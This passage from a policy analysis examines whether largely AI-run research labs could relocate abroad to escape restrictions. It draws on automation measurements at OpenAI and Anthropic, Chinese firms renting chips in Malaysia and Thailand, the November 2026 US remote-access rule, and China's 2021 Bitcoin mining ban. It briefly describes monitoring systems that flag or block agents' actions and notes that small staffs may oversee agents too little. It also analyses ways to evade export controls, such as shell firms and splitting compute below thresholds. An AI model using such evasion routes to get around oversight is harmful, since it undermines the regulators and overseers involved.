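This may soon change, because Emberson found that the value of researchers' agent use at OpenAI had recently been doubling about every month. Six more doublings would raise the 300 researchers' bill to $11.5 billion a year. A laboratory that replaced people with agents at that rate would need far more chips, though it would need fewer visas.

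OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them. A company could then leave 40% of a team behind and still do as much research as it did before it had agents. But its competitors also have agents, and they would still have all their staff.

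The question was hypothetical, and nobody had to work with the smaller team. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. OpenAI's 40% figure may have similar problems.

### How much research Anthropic's agents lead

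Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces three sets of figures: how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. The first set counts all of the company's AI research and development, including work that people keep for themselves.

For the first, Anthropic used a scale designed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely on its own. At the level just below full autonomy, AI leads, meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude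 then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

In August, Claude led about 26% of the work Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely alone. Even "AI-led" work has a human supervisor. Anthropic weights the tasks by the human working time they take, but it relied on Claude to judge Claude's contribution.

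Between August and October, METR studied Anthropic using internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and staff interviews. It estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This is much faster than the 1.15 to 1.2 times that *My picture of the present in AI* gives for AI progress as a whole, but agents do best on clearly defined tasks. According to a summary by Globaia, the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

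Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

### Experiments with and without a set goal

The Institute for Progress cites two Anthropic experiments as evidence that agents can replace researchers' labour. In the first, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as possible without failing correctness tests. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast by April 2026, and that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

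The second is the project on weak-to-strong supervision, in which the agents recovered 97% of the gap between teacher and student, and two human researchers recovered 23%. The Institute calls these figures performance improvements, but they are shares of the gap recovered (PGR).

The Institute describes the time budgets as similar because the agents took five days and the people seven. But the agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112. The result therefore does not show that one agent is four times as good as one researcher.

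In both experiments, people set the goal and decided how to score the results. Anthropic says setting the direction was the only meaningful thing people did in the second. A laboratory that wanted to continue one narrow, forbidden project abroad might therefore need only a few people. It would need more if the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, as happened in the second experiment, and somebody had to work out why.

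To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared this suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

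Anthropic chose moments when the person's choice could have been better, so the 64% does not mean that Claude usually has better judgement than the researchers. The rise is more informative because both models faced the same moments. Choosing the next step in an investigation is easier than deciding which investigation to begin, and Anthropic considers people better than Claude at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

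### The forecast of 99% by 2032

METR has forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. The Institute for Progress describes the forecasting model as simple and based on current trends, including the length of software tasks that AI can complete, so the forecast depends on those trends continuing.

The Institute says that the length of the tasks AI can manage doubles about every seven months, while Anthropic says that the doubling time has fallen to about four. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take a person 12 hours. AI would need a little over seven more doublings to manage tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours. This would take until mid-2030 at the slower pace but only until the second half of 2028 at the faster one. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

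Even if the forecast is right, a laboratory that automates 99% of its tasks need not dismiss 99% of its staff. If 300 people do all the research today, three could do the 1% that still needs people. With enough chips, the company could instead keep all 300 and do a hundred times as much research. A company racing competitors would probably prefer to keep its staff and do more research. After a restriction, a company with few chips abroad might have to settle for three people and the same amount of research as today.

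The last 1% might also include the hardest decisions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that even if agents do most research tasks, one activity that still needs people, such as setting the overall direction, could hold back the rest.

### Whether staff numbers are falling

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects. They do not discuss relocation, but three of the measures bear on it.

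One indicator is the number of AI researchers at a company, broken down by team and seniority. This excludes sales staff, lawyers and people who build products on top of existing models. A fall in the number would suggest that a few researchers can do the necessary work with AI's help, and there would be fewer people to persuade to emigrate. But the number can also change for other reasons, such as a shortage of funding or a new strategy.

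Another sign is how a company divides its compute among training, experiments, its own agents and its customers. If the agents' share grows, especially compared with the customers' share, AI is probably doing more of the research. This would make relocation somewhat easier because agents, unlike most big training runs, do not need one large site.

The third is capital's share of research spending:

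Capital share = compute costs of research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

A laboratory that spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute spending and changes nothing else, the share rises to 89% without any reduction in staff. Chan and colleagues note that larger training runs, higher chip prices or waste could also raise the share. A high capital share means that a company wanting to leave spends most of its research budget on compute, which is the hardest part to replace abroad.

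Until AI can do everything, automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, because each person's decisions direct more research. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that staff numbers could stay high or even rise as long as some essential work needs people.

Public surveys show only the minimum size of AI research teams. Anthropic had at least 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, because it polled that many. The typical respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, although Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Such a gain would let the company cut its research staff or attempt more projects, but the poll does not show which it did.

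### The jobs that remain

People still choose research directions, check results, run data centres, protect the laboratory and raise money. The table sorts these jobs by where the people doing them have to be. The last column is an inference from what each job involves.

| Job | What agents can already do | Where people must be |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions | Suggest experiments and next steps | Anywhere |
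| Checking results | Find bugs and flag suspicious work | Anywhere |
| Supervising training runs | Complete most monitoring tasks | Anywhere with a secure connection |
| Adapting inference software to new chips | A minority of complex tasks | Mostly anywhere |
| Running data centres | Diagnose software faults | At the site, to replace chips and maintain power and cooling |
| Security | Watch other agents and block some actions | At the site to guard the building; anywhere for computer security |
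| Raising money | Prepare documents | Anywhere, with visits to investors |

Checking AI agents' work may take fewer people than one might expect from its volume. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week but sends only the 50 or so most urgent to people. If each took two hours to review, two or three employees could handle them all. Another system blocks dangerous actions before an agent carries them out. It blocked about one in every 47,000 actions in August.

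These systems look for dangerous behaviour. Checking whether a scientific result is true can take much longer, and Anthropic expects human review to slow development if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. A laboratory could keep its staff small by checking less. But Chan and colleagues warn that fewer researchers could mean too little oversight of the agents, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors.

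OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, and the owner of a foreign data centre would normally supply the technicians and guards who must be near the machines. The people who choose the research and judge its results are scarcer and would be harder to move, but they could work from San Francisco while the chips ran in Norway.

Researchers could legally stay in the United States and direct agents abroad if the restriction covered only experiments on computers inside the country. If it also forbade people in the United States to direct such research elsewhere, they would have to emigrate, even though they could do the work remotely. A government that wanted to keep research from moving abroad would have good reason to write the broader rule.

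### Why a small staff is also vulnerable

A company could move 20 people much more easily than several hundred. It would need fewer visas and could afford to compensate each family for the disruption. It might also move them before officials noticed, which would weaken Woodruff's argument that an AI company's staff is too large to leave secretly.

But the government would have only 20 people to watch. It could identify them from the company's records and warn each of them about the penalties for taking controlled technology abroad. It could also try to persuade them to stay, for example by offering to fund permitted research. The records might also show who mattered most. Chan and colleagues suggest compute budgets as one rough sign of a researcher's performance, and OpenAI's heaviest users of agents spend almost ten times as much as the median.

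Rivals could try to hire the researchers an automated lab still needs. Offering ten of them $100 million each would cost $1 billion, about a tenth of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for one quarter. The researchers could not lawfully bring the model weights with them, but they would know which experiments had worked. If the lab were moving abroad, a competitor in its home country could also offer them jobs that let them stay.

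Losing one person also does more damage to a small team. Suppose each employee has an 80% chance of agreeing to emigrate. A laboratory with 300 researchers would keep about 240 and could probably reassign most of the missing people's work. A laboratory that depended on five irreplaceable people would have only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of keeping all five.

The company could reduce this risk by training a second person for each of the five jobs. The chance that at least one person for every job would relocate then rises to 0.96⁵, or 82%, and the essential staff is still only ten. This assumes people decide independently, but close colleagues may decide together, and a rival that wanted one of them could hire both.

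## What happened when computing moved abroad

A company can use computers abroad without moving its staff. Chinese AI developers have done this since at least 2024, because the United States barred them from buying its best AI chips but let them rent the same chips in other countries until November 2026. Bitcoin miners, who run a computing business with few employees, had to move or hide when China banned mining in 2021. Neither case involved an AI-run laboratory, but they are the closest precedents for relocating one.

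### Sixty hard drives to Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. The engineers fed the data into about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which their employer had rented in a Malaysian data centre. They later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

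The company sent people because it expected an internet transfer to take months. At 100 megabits per second the transfer would take 74 days, so the company probably had a connection close to that speed. A fast line could have moved the data in under a day. A laboratory with a slow line could still relocate quickly if somebody carried the disks.

Preparation took much longer than the flight. The engineers spent more than eight weeks in China refining the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be hard to make once the data was abroad. AI agents might shorten this stage, since they could run on the rented servers and fix problems there.

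The company also had to disguise itself. It first used the data centre in July 2024, through a Singapore subsidiary. When Nvidia and its suppliers began to check more strictly who was using their chips, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian firm instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. It split the drives among four suitcases to make customs officers less suspicious. The Malaysian government later said it was checking the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

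This was a small project by the standards of the leading companies. If each server held eight H100s, a common arrangement, the company had 2,400 chips. Running at 35% of their peak speed, they would take almost four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

### Training abroad and running models at home

By 2026 the arrangement had a name in China, 外训内推, which means training models abroad and running them at home. People in the data centre business told 财经 that many Chinese AI companies had adopted it as a compromise. China has plenty of low-end and mid-range computing power but too few of the best chips, which are needed more for training models than for running them.

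The same division would suit an AI-run laboratory whose home country lacked good chips. Its agents use inference, so they could stay at home with their supervisors and send only the large experiments abroad. It would be less suitable for a laboratory trying to escape a ban, because the agents would still be doing research in the country that forbade it.

Data centres in South-East Asia grew quickly to meet demand from Chinese and Western customers. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research figures cited by 财经. That is more than twice the power of Colossus 2, but contracted capacity includes unfinished buildings and data centres without AI chips.

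Huang and Lin report that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. In 2026, Thailand approved a $24.8 billion project to add servers for TikTok, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

A region can therefore become a serious destination within about three years, which weakens the view that computers tie AI research to the United States. But the growth depended on American chips, and the US government could restrict their supply.

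### Moonshot's chips in Thailand

On July 22, 2026, shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios, the White House official who accused the company of distillation, also accused it of breaking American export rules. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The article's headline goes further than this sentence, in which Kratsios described the training only as likely and did not say that the Thai chips had trained K3 in particular. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

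*China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the US government's accusation that Moonshot both rented chips abroad and brought chips to China, where its staff already are.

Smuggling may have supplied Chinese companies with a great deal of computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. China counts servers by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by where it first shipped them. A server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures for trade between the two.

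Some of these imports are ordinary servers that China may legally buy. But the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that they contained AI chips. If the estimate is right, moving computing abroad was only one of the ways Chinese companies coped with the controls, so the progress of their models cannot be used to judge how well the move worked.

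Renting abroad was mostly legal when Kratsios wrote. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The main exceptions, according to 财经, were that a company under American sanctions needed permission to rent, and that no company could use a shell firm to deceive the provider about who controlled it. The company with the suitcases may have come close to breaking the rule on shell firms.

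### The American rule of November 2026

The US government closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who sends advanced American chips to a data centre, wherever it is, needs a licence if they know it will supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and officials decide on licences case by case.

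The rule also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, its owner needs a licence. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Those that continue without a licence may lose access to further American chips.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

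1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 35% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 12 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold of 760 H100s therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips for small experiments but not for training a large model. The 2025 project in Malaysia would have reached about three times the threshold if its servers held H100s.

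A company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training run between connected sites, because the rule applies to the total number of chips in data centres that share work over a network. But it could perhaps rent fewer than 760 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. These would be useless for one large training run, but research agents can work separately, so they could still make good use of the chips. The rule is therefore better suited to stopping the training of large models abroad than to stopping AI-run research there.

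Another gap is that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

The penalties may be the most worrying part for a country considering hosting restricted work. The Bureau threatens to impose import restrictions, and tighter controls on the chips they can buy, on governments that tolerate evasion. A country that welcomed one AI company might therefore put its whole data centre industry at risk.

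The controls may not last in this form. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that the government issued them as President Trump left to meet President Xi in China, and that Trump often threatens technology restrictions before such meetings. The Commerce Department was also under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling.

### Delays at Moonshot and Z.AI

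Chinese companies expected the rule. A week before it took effect, The Business Times reported that some had asked data centre operators about reserving Nvidia chips and that a large cloud provider had discussed doing the same (*China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal*, 2026). An American company that expected a limit on automated research would have the same reason to reserve foreign computers early.

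The best evidence of the rule's harm comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), in which anonymous sources describe two companies' plans. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. If release times depended only on computing power, a doubling of the interval would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad. But release times also depend on whether the company redesigns its models, changes its priorities or finds more Chinese chips.

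Moonshot was estimating the effect of a complete loss of access, which had not happened when the article appeared. The company also had a reason to exaggerate the harm if it hoped for a licence, or to understate it if it wanted to reassure investors.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November deadline for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The delay began before the chip rule took effect, and one cause was that OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

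In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, better design made up for some of the missing computing power.

The effects on data centres came within days. Nvidia told partners, including Dell and Supermicro, to suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to an industry insider quoted by Yicai Global. A company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese customers asked to extend its loans, and the lenders delayed. Nanos and colleagues note that some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips.

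A rule meant to keep Chinese laboratories out of the region's data centres could make room for an American laboratory that wanted computers abroad, as long as its own government allowed the move. The data centres were approaching American companies to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips also fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index cited by The Business Times, though a single month's fall of 7% may have other causes.

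### Why the Chinese case is only a partial test

These companies went abroad because they could not get enough good chips at home. China did not forbid their research, so their staff could stay in Beijing and take part without hiding it from their own government. In a case of research flight, the home government would be trying to stop the work, and the police could arrest staff who stayed to direct it.

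An American company that left to escape a research limit would also be in a worse position than the Chinese companies were, because one government would have power over its chips, people, weights and money. For the Chinese companies, a foreign government controlled the chips and their home government controlled the people.

The engineers in Malaysia prepared the data and trained the model themselves, and nothing in the reports suggests that AI agents ran their experiments. The case shows that people can work away from their computers, but not whether a company can do without most of those people.

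### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency that uses a competition between computers to keep its records trustworthy. Each computer makes trillions of guesses per second until one of them finds a number that fits the latest batch of transactions, called a block. The winner receives new bitcoins. This process is called mining, and the hash rate is the number of guesses that all the computers make each second. A warehouse with thousands of mining machines needs some technicians, electricians and guards but no researchers.

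China dominated Bitcoin mining because it had cheap coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and cheap hydropower in Sichuan. In May 2021 the central government announced a crackdown, citing financial risks, and over the following weeks provinces ordered mines to close. Officials also objected to mining's high energy use.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked where mining took place. China's share of the hash rate had already fallen from about 76% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, so the ban did not start the decline. In July and August 2021 the recorded share was zero.

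| Share of the world's hash rate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| Canada | 3% | 10% | 6% |

The worldwide hash rate fell by 38% in June 2021, according to the Cambridge researchers, then rose by 20% over July and August. It had returned to its May level by about December, roughly seven months after the government announced the crackdown.

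These shares can overstate how much mining moved, because when Chinese machines stop, every other country's share rises even if nobody there buys a machine. The amount of mining is a better measure. If the total hash rate was 100 before the ban, China had about 45 and other countries about 55. The total then fell 38% and rose 20% from that low, to about 74 (62 × 1.2), apparently all outside China. By the end of August, other countries had therefore added about 19, or roughly two-fifths of what China had lost.

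Some of these machines had come from China and others were new. The figures do not distinguish between them, so they do not show how much was relocation and how much displacement.

Bitcoin's design encouraged other miners to fill the gap. The system pays out roughly the same number of bitcoins however many machines compete, so when 38% of the computing power disappears, each remaining machine earns on average about 1.6 times as many once the system has adjusted. AI laboratories get no similar automatic bonus when a rival stops work, although chips may become cheaper to rent.

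Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and a border with China, but mining machines arrived faster than it could build power stations. The new mines strained the electricity grid, the authorities rationed their supply, and Kazakhstan's share of mining fell from 18% to 13% in five months.

### Covert mining and the Cambridge data

China's recorded share of zero in July and August 2021 was almost certainly wrong. In September it jumped to 22%, second only to the United States, and nobody could have built that many secret mines in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had never stopped. They had probably hidden behind foreign internet addresses during the crackdown, then grown confident enough to use Chinese ones again.

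The error comes from how the researchers gathered the data. Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its members' computing power and shares the winnings. Several large pools, including BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC, told Cambridge which countries their members' internet addresses belonged to. The researchers assumed that the rest of the world's miners were spread across countries in the same proportions.

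Cambridge's estimates of where Bitcoin is mined can mislead. The mining pools that supplied data had only a minority of the world's hash rate, and several had Chinese roots, so their members may not have been typical. The estimates also count a miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Ireland as Irish. Cambridge warned that Ireland and Germany had surprisingly high shares although it knew of no large mines there.

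The worldwide total is more reliable, because the researchers can calculate it without knowing where any machine is:

Hash rate ≈ difficulty × 2³² ÷ average seconds between blocks

Bitcoin's difficulty is a number that the network adjusts about every two weeks so that a new block appears every 10 minutes on average. In May 2021 it was about 25 trillion, which gives a hash rate of roughly 1.8 × 10²⁰ guesses per second. If 38% of the machines stop before the next adjustment, the average wait grows from 10 minutes to about 16. Daily estimates of the hash rate vary because luck affects how soon each block appears, but a fall as large as June's is still clearly visible.

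The total hash rate therefore shows that a great many Chinese machines switched off in June, and the later shares show that many were running in China by the autumn. The hash rate had recovered by January 2022, so China's 21% share was nearly half of what it had mined before the ban. Some of the apparent growth abroad in the summer must also have been disguised Chinese mining, so the estimate that other countries replaced two-fifths of the loss by August is probably too high.

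### Why AI clusters are harder to move than mining machines

An AI cluster is much harder to move by lorry than mining machines. A typical mining machine in 2021 weighed about 15 kilograms and drew about 3 kilowatts. Chinese miners were used to moving their machines, since many took them to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season and back north when it ended.

| | Mining machines in 2021 | AI cluster |
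|---|---|---|
| Portability | One person can carry a machine, and it works on its own | A full rack of the newest chips weighs more than a tonne |
| Networking | An ordinary internet connection | Very fast links between chips for large training runs |
| Cooling | Fans | Often pipes and pumps for liquid |
| Supply | Mainly Chinese manufacturers that sold abroad freely | Mainly American designs under export controls |
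| Value per unit | Several thousand dollars | Hundreds of thousands of dollars per server |

A partial move may achieve less for an AI company than for a miner, mainly because large training runs need many chips networked together. A miner who moves 1,000 of 10,000 machines to Texas immediately earns a tenth of the old income, but an AI company that moves a tenth of its chips may be unable to do a large training run at all. Its agents could still run small experiments.

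A company can easily afford to fly a $400,000 server abroad, because freight costs little compared with the server. But if the server lasts four years, it loses more than $8,000 in value for every month it spends in a crate, about as much as a mining machine cost in 2021. Owners of AI chips therefore have a strong reason to leave them where they are and rent others at the destination, as the Chinese developers did.

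Miners also moved their machines into rough buildings. They could put them in a shipping container beside a power station and accept frequent interruptions, since a machine that lost power just started guessing again when the power returned. A large training run needs a steadier power supply. It can resume from a saved copy of the model, but thousands of expensive chips sit idle until it does.

China also had no need to keep the machines. It wanted mining to stop inside its borders, and it let owners sell or export their equipment. A government that regarded AI as vital to national security would be less willing to let AI chips leave the country.

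### Speed, completeness and staff

Mining recovered in about seven months because it needed only machines and electricity, and a machine works as well in Texas as in Sichuan. The Chinese AI developer needed only about two months of preparation and a flight because the Malaysian data centre already existed. Building up Johor's data centres had taken more than two years. A laboratory that had already rented computers abroad might therefore move a project faster than the miners did, but one that had to wait for new buildings would take far longer.

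Neither restriction worked completely. Perhaps half of China's mining continued despite the ban, even though mines are noisy and hot and use a lot of electricity. A small AI project would be easier to hide than a large mine, and the American rule is not meant to stop Chinese companies from renting a few hundred chips. The rule is more effective against large projects, because Nvidia can suspend shipments to a whole region within days and data centre owners depend on continued deliveries.

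The miners could leave most of their workers behind because technicians in Kazakhstan or Texas could do the same job. The Chinese developers kept nearly all their staff and sent four people on a trip abroad. Like a mining operation, an AI-run laboratory could work wherever there were suitable chips, but like the Chinese developers, it would need a few people who knew what to do with the results. Under a ban, those people could not safely stay in their home country.

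## Whether the historical comparison still holds

Bitcoin miners left China within months of a ban, while American stem cell scientists mostly stayed at home through more than seven years of restrictions. Anyone who cites the scientists as evidence that AI-run research would stay put has to explain why it would behave like them and not like the miners. The argument against citing them has four steps:

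1. Past restrictions on research caused little research flight.
2. They caused little because scientists were reluctant to move.
3. AI-run research lacks this cause, because agents do most of the work.
4. The past therefore does not show that flight of AI-run research would be small.

This argument combines points that different writers make separately. It removes one reason to expect few laboratories to relocate, but gives no reason to expect that many will. Someone could accept every step and still think that a shortage of chips or an export ban would keep laboratories at home.

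### Whether past restrictions caused little flight

The evidence that few scientists relocate comes mainly from the stem cell case, in which the government limited funding but left the research legal. Some scientists have left because of other rules. Futurism's *Scientists Are Fleeing America's Rules About Gene-Editing Animals* reports that some researchers moved their laboratories out of the United States after the Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2017 to regulate animals with intentionally altered DNA like veterinary drugs. This shows that relocation happens, but not how often.

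If flight includes displacement, the claim is wrong even for stem cells. In the figures that Vakili and colleagues collected, Germany, which restricted research on human embryonic stem cells, published 4% of the world's papers on them and 8% of those on other stem cells. Israel and Singapore, which allowed the research, each published 4% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but only 1% of those on other stem cells. The claim holds for relocation under a funding limit but is unproven for relocation under a ban.

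### Why scientists stayed

Many scientists are willing to move abroad. *International Mobility of Research Scientists*, which draws on a large survey called GlobSci, classed 24% of researchers as foreign-born and another 30% as having returned after studying or working abroad. The remaining 46% were non-mobile. Since more than half had crossed a border at some point, reluctance alone is a poor explanation for why so few crossed one to escape the 2001 policy. There are four other possible reasons, and automation would affect each differently.

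| Possible reason for little relocation | Stem cell scientists after 2001 | AI-run research under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to move | Strong | Applies to executives and remaining staff, not to agents |
| Replacement funding | Strong | Of little use, since money does not make banned work legal |
| Partial restriction | Strong, since the research stayed legal | Depends on how much the ban covers |
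| Collaboration across borders | Fairly strong | Technically easy, but export controls could forbid it |
| Reach of home law and markets | Almost none | Strong |

Replacement funding came from states and private donors. Furman and colleagues compare the stem cell scientists with earlier researchers who used mice bred to develop cancer. When the chemical company DuPont enforced strict patent rights over these mice, many researchers ignored the restrictions or found ways around them, and those with the most resources did the most to resist. A well-funded laboratory may therefore try to get around a rule before relocating. AI companies have far more money than any university laboratory, but under a ban they would have no permitted source of funding to switch to. They could only argue that the ban's definition did not cover their work.

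Partial restrictions are likely to remain common. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes proposals that politicians published in November. California's proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. A revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors. Measures like these would mostly supervise or interrupt research rather than forbid it, so a company could do most of its work at home and would have less reason to leave.

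Collaboration would be easier for agents than it was for biologists, because a foreign partner can receive code and results in seconds. But the biologists' collaborations were legal, whereas export controls could prohibit an AI company from sending its model to a foreign partner.

Home law hardly affected stem cell scientists who emigrated, because American funding rules no longer mattered to them once they were in London. Governments can pursue companies more easily. *AI regulation* describes a game in which a government restricts companies, the companies comply or try to exploit differences between countries to evade the rules, and the government then accepts the evasion or extends its rules across borders. The United States went further in June 2026, when it controlled access to Anthropic's models. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council,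 calls those controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The historical record therefore contains little evidence about such controls, which might affect relocation more than any other factor.

The second step is therefore only partly right. The scientists' reluctance to move was one of several causes, and California's money probably mattered too. Under a ban on AI-run research, replacement funding would no longer help keep the work at home, which would make relocation more likely. But home law would bind companies in a way that it never bound the scientists, which would make relocation less likely.

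### Removing one obstacle when another remains

AI agents have no families or careers to keep them in California, but this makes a laboratory more mobile only if people are what keeps it there. Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that they are not, and describes the leading developers as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". Leicht was responding to Europeans who hoped to attract Anthropic after the Pentagon moved to bar it from defence contracts. They thought of the company as a group of engineers who might be persuaded to move from San Francisco to Paris.

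By Leicht's count, Anthropic was due to receive about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from a single project. All of Europe's public supercomputers together had about 57,000 AI chips. The comparison is rough because the chips differ in power and the European figure leaves out commercial data centres.

A simple model shows how much difference automation would make. Suppose that research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so that extra labour is useless without the compute to go with it. Then:

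Relocated capacity = the smaller of the labour share and the compute share available abroad

In a hypothetical example, a human-staffed laboratory persuades 5% of its staff to emigrate and finds 10% of its original compute abroad. It keeps 5% of its original capacity, and half of its foreign chips sit idle because it has too few people to use them.

In an AI-run laboratory, agents do 90% of the labour and the company can copy all of them. If 5% of the staff move, the labour share is:

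(90% × 1) + (10% × 0.05) = 90.5%

The AI-run laboratory retains 90% of its labour after relocating, 18 times the human laboratory's share. But its capacity is only twice as high, at 10% of the original rather than 5%, because it is now limited by compute. If foreign compute rises to 60% of the original, the AI-run laboratory's capacity also rises to 60%, while the human laboratory gains nothing. The benefit of automation therefore depends on how much compute is available abroad.

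### How far labour can replace compute

The rule that the smaller share decides is an extreme assumption. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour. They used estimates of staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how much more compute the companies used per researcher when compute became cheaper relative to researchers.

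The elasticity of substitution measures how easily researchers and chips can replace each other. At zero, neither can replace the other, as the simple model assumes. Above one, they replace each other fairly easily, for example because good researchers can design experiments that need fewer chips. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58 in the basic version of their analysis. When they accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, their estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

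The table applies both results to the invented laboratories. For the higher elasticity, it assumes that labour and compute are equally important.

| Laboratory | Labour share | Foreign compute | Capacity if neither replaces the other | Capacity at an elasticity of 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-staffed | 5% | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| AI-run | 90.5% | 10% | 10% | 43% |
| Human-staffed | 5% | 60% | 5% | 27% |
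| AI-run | 90.5% | 60% | 60% | 75% |

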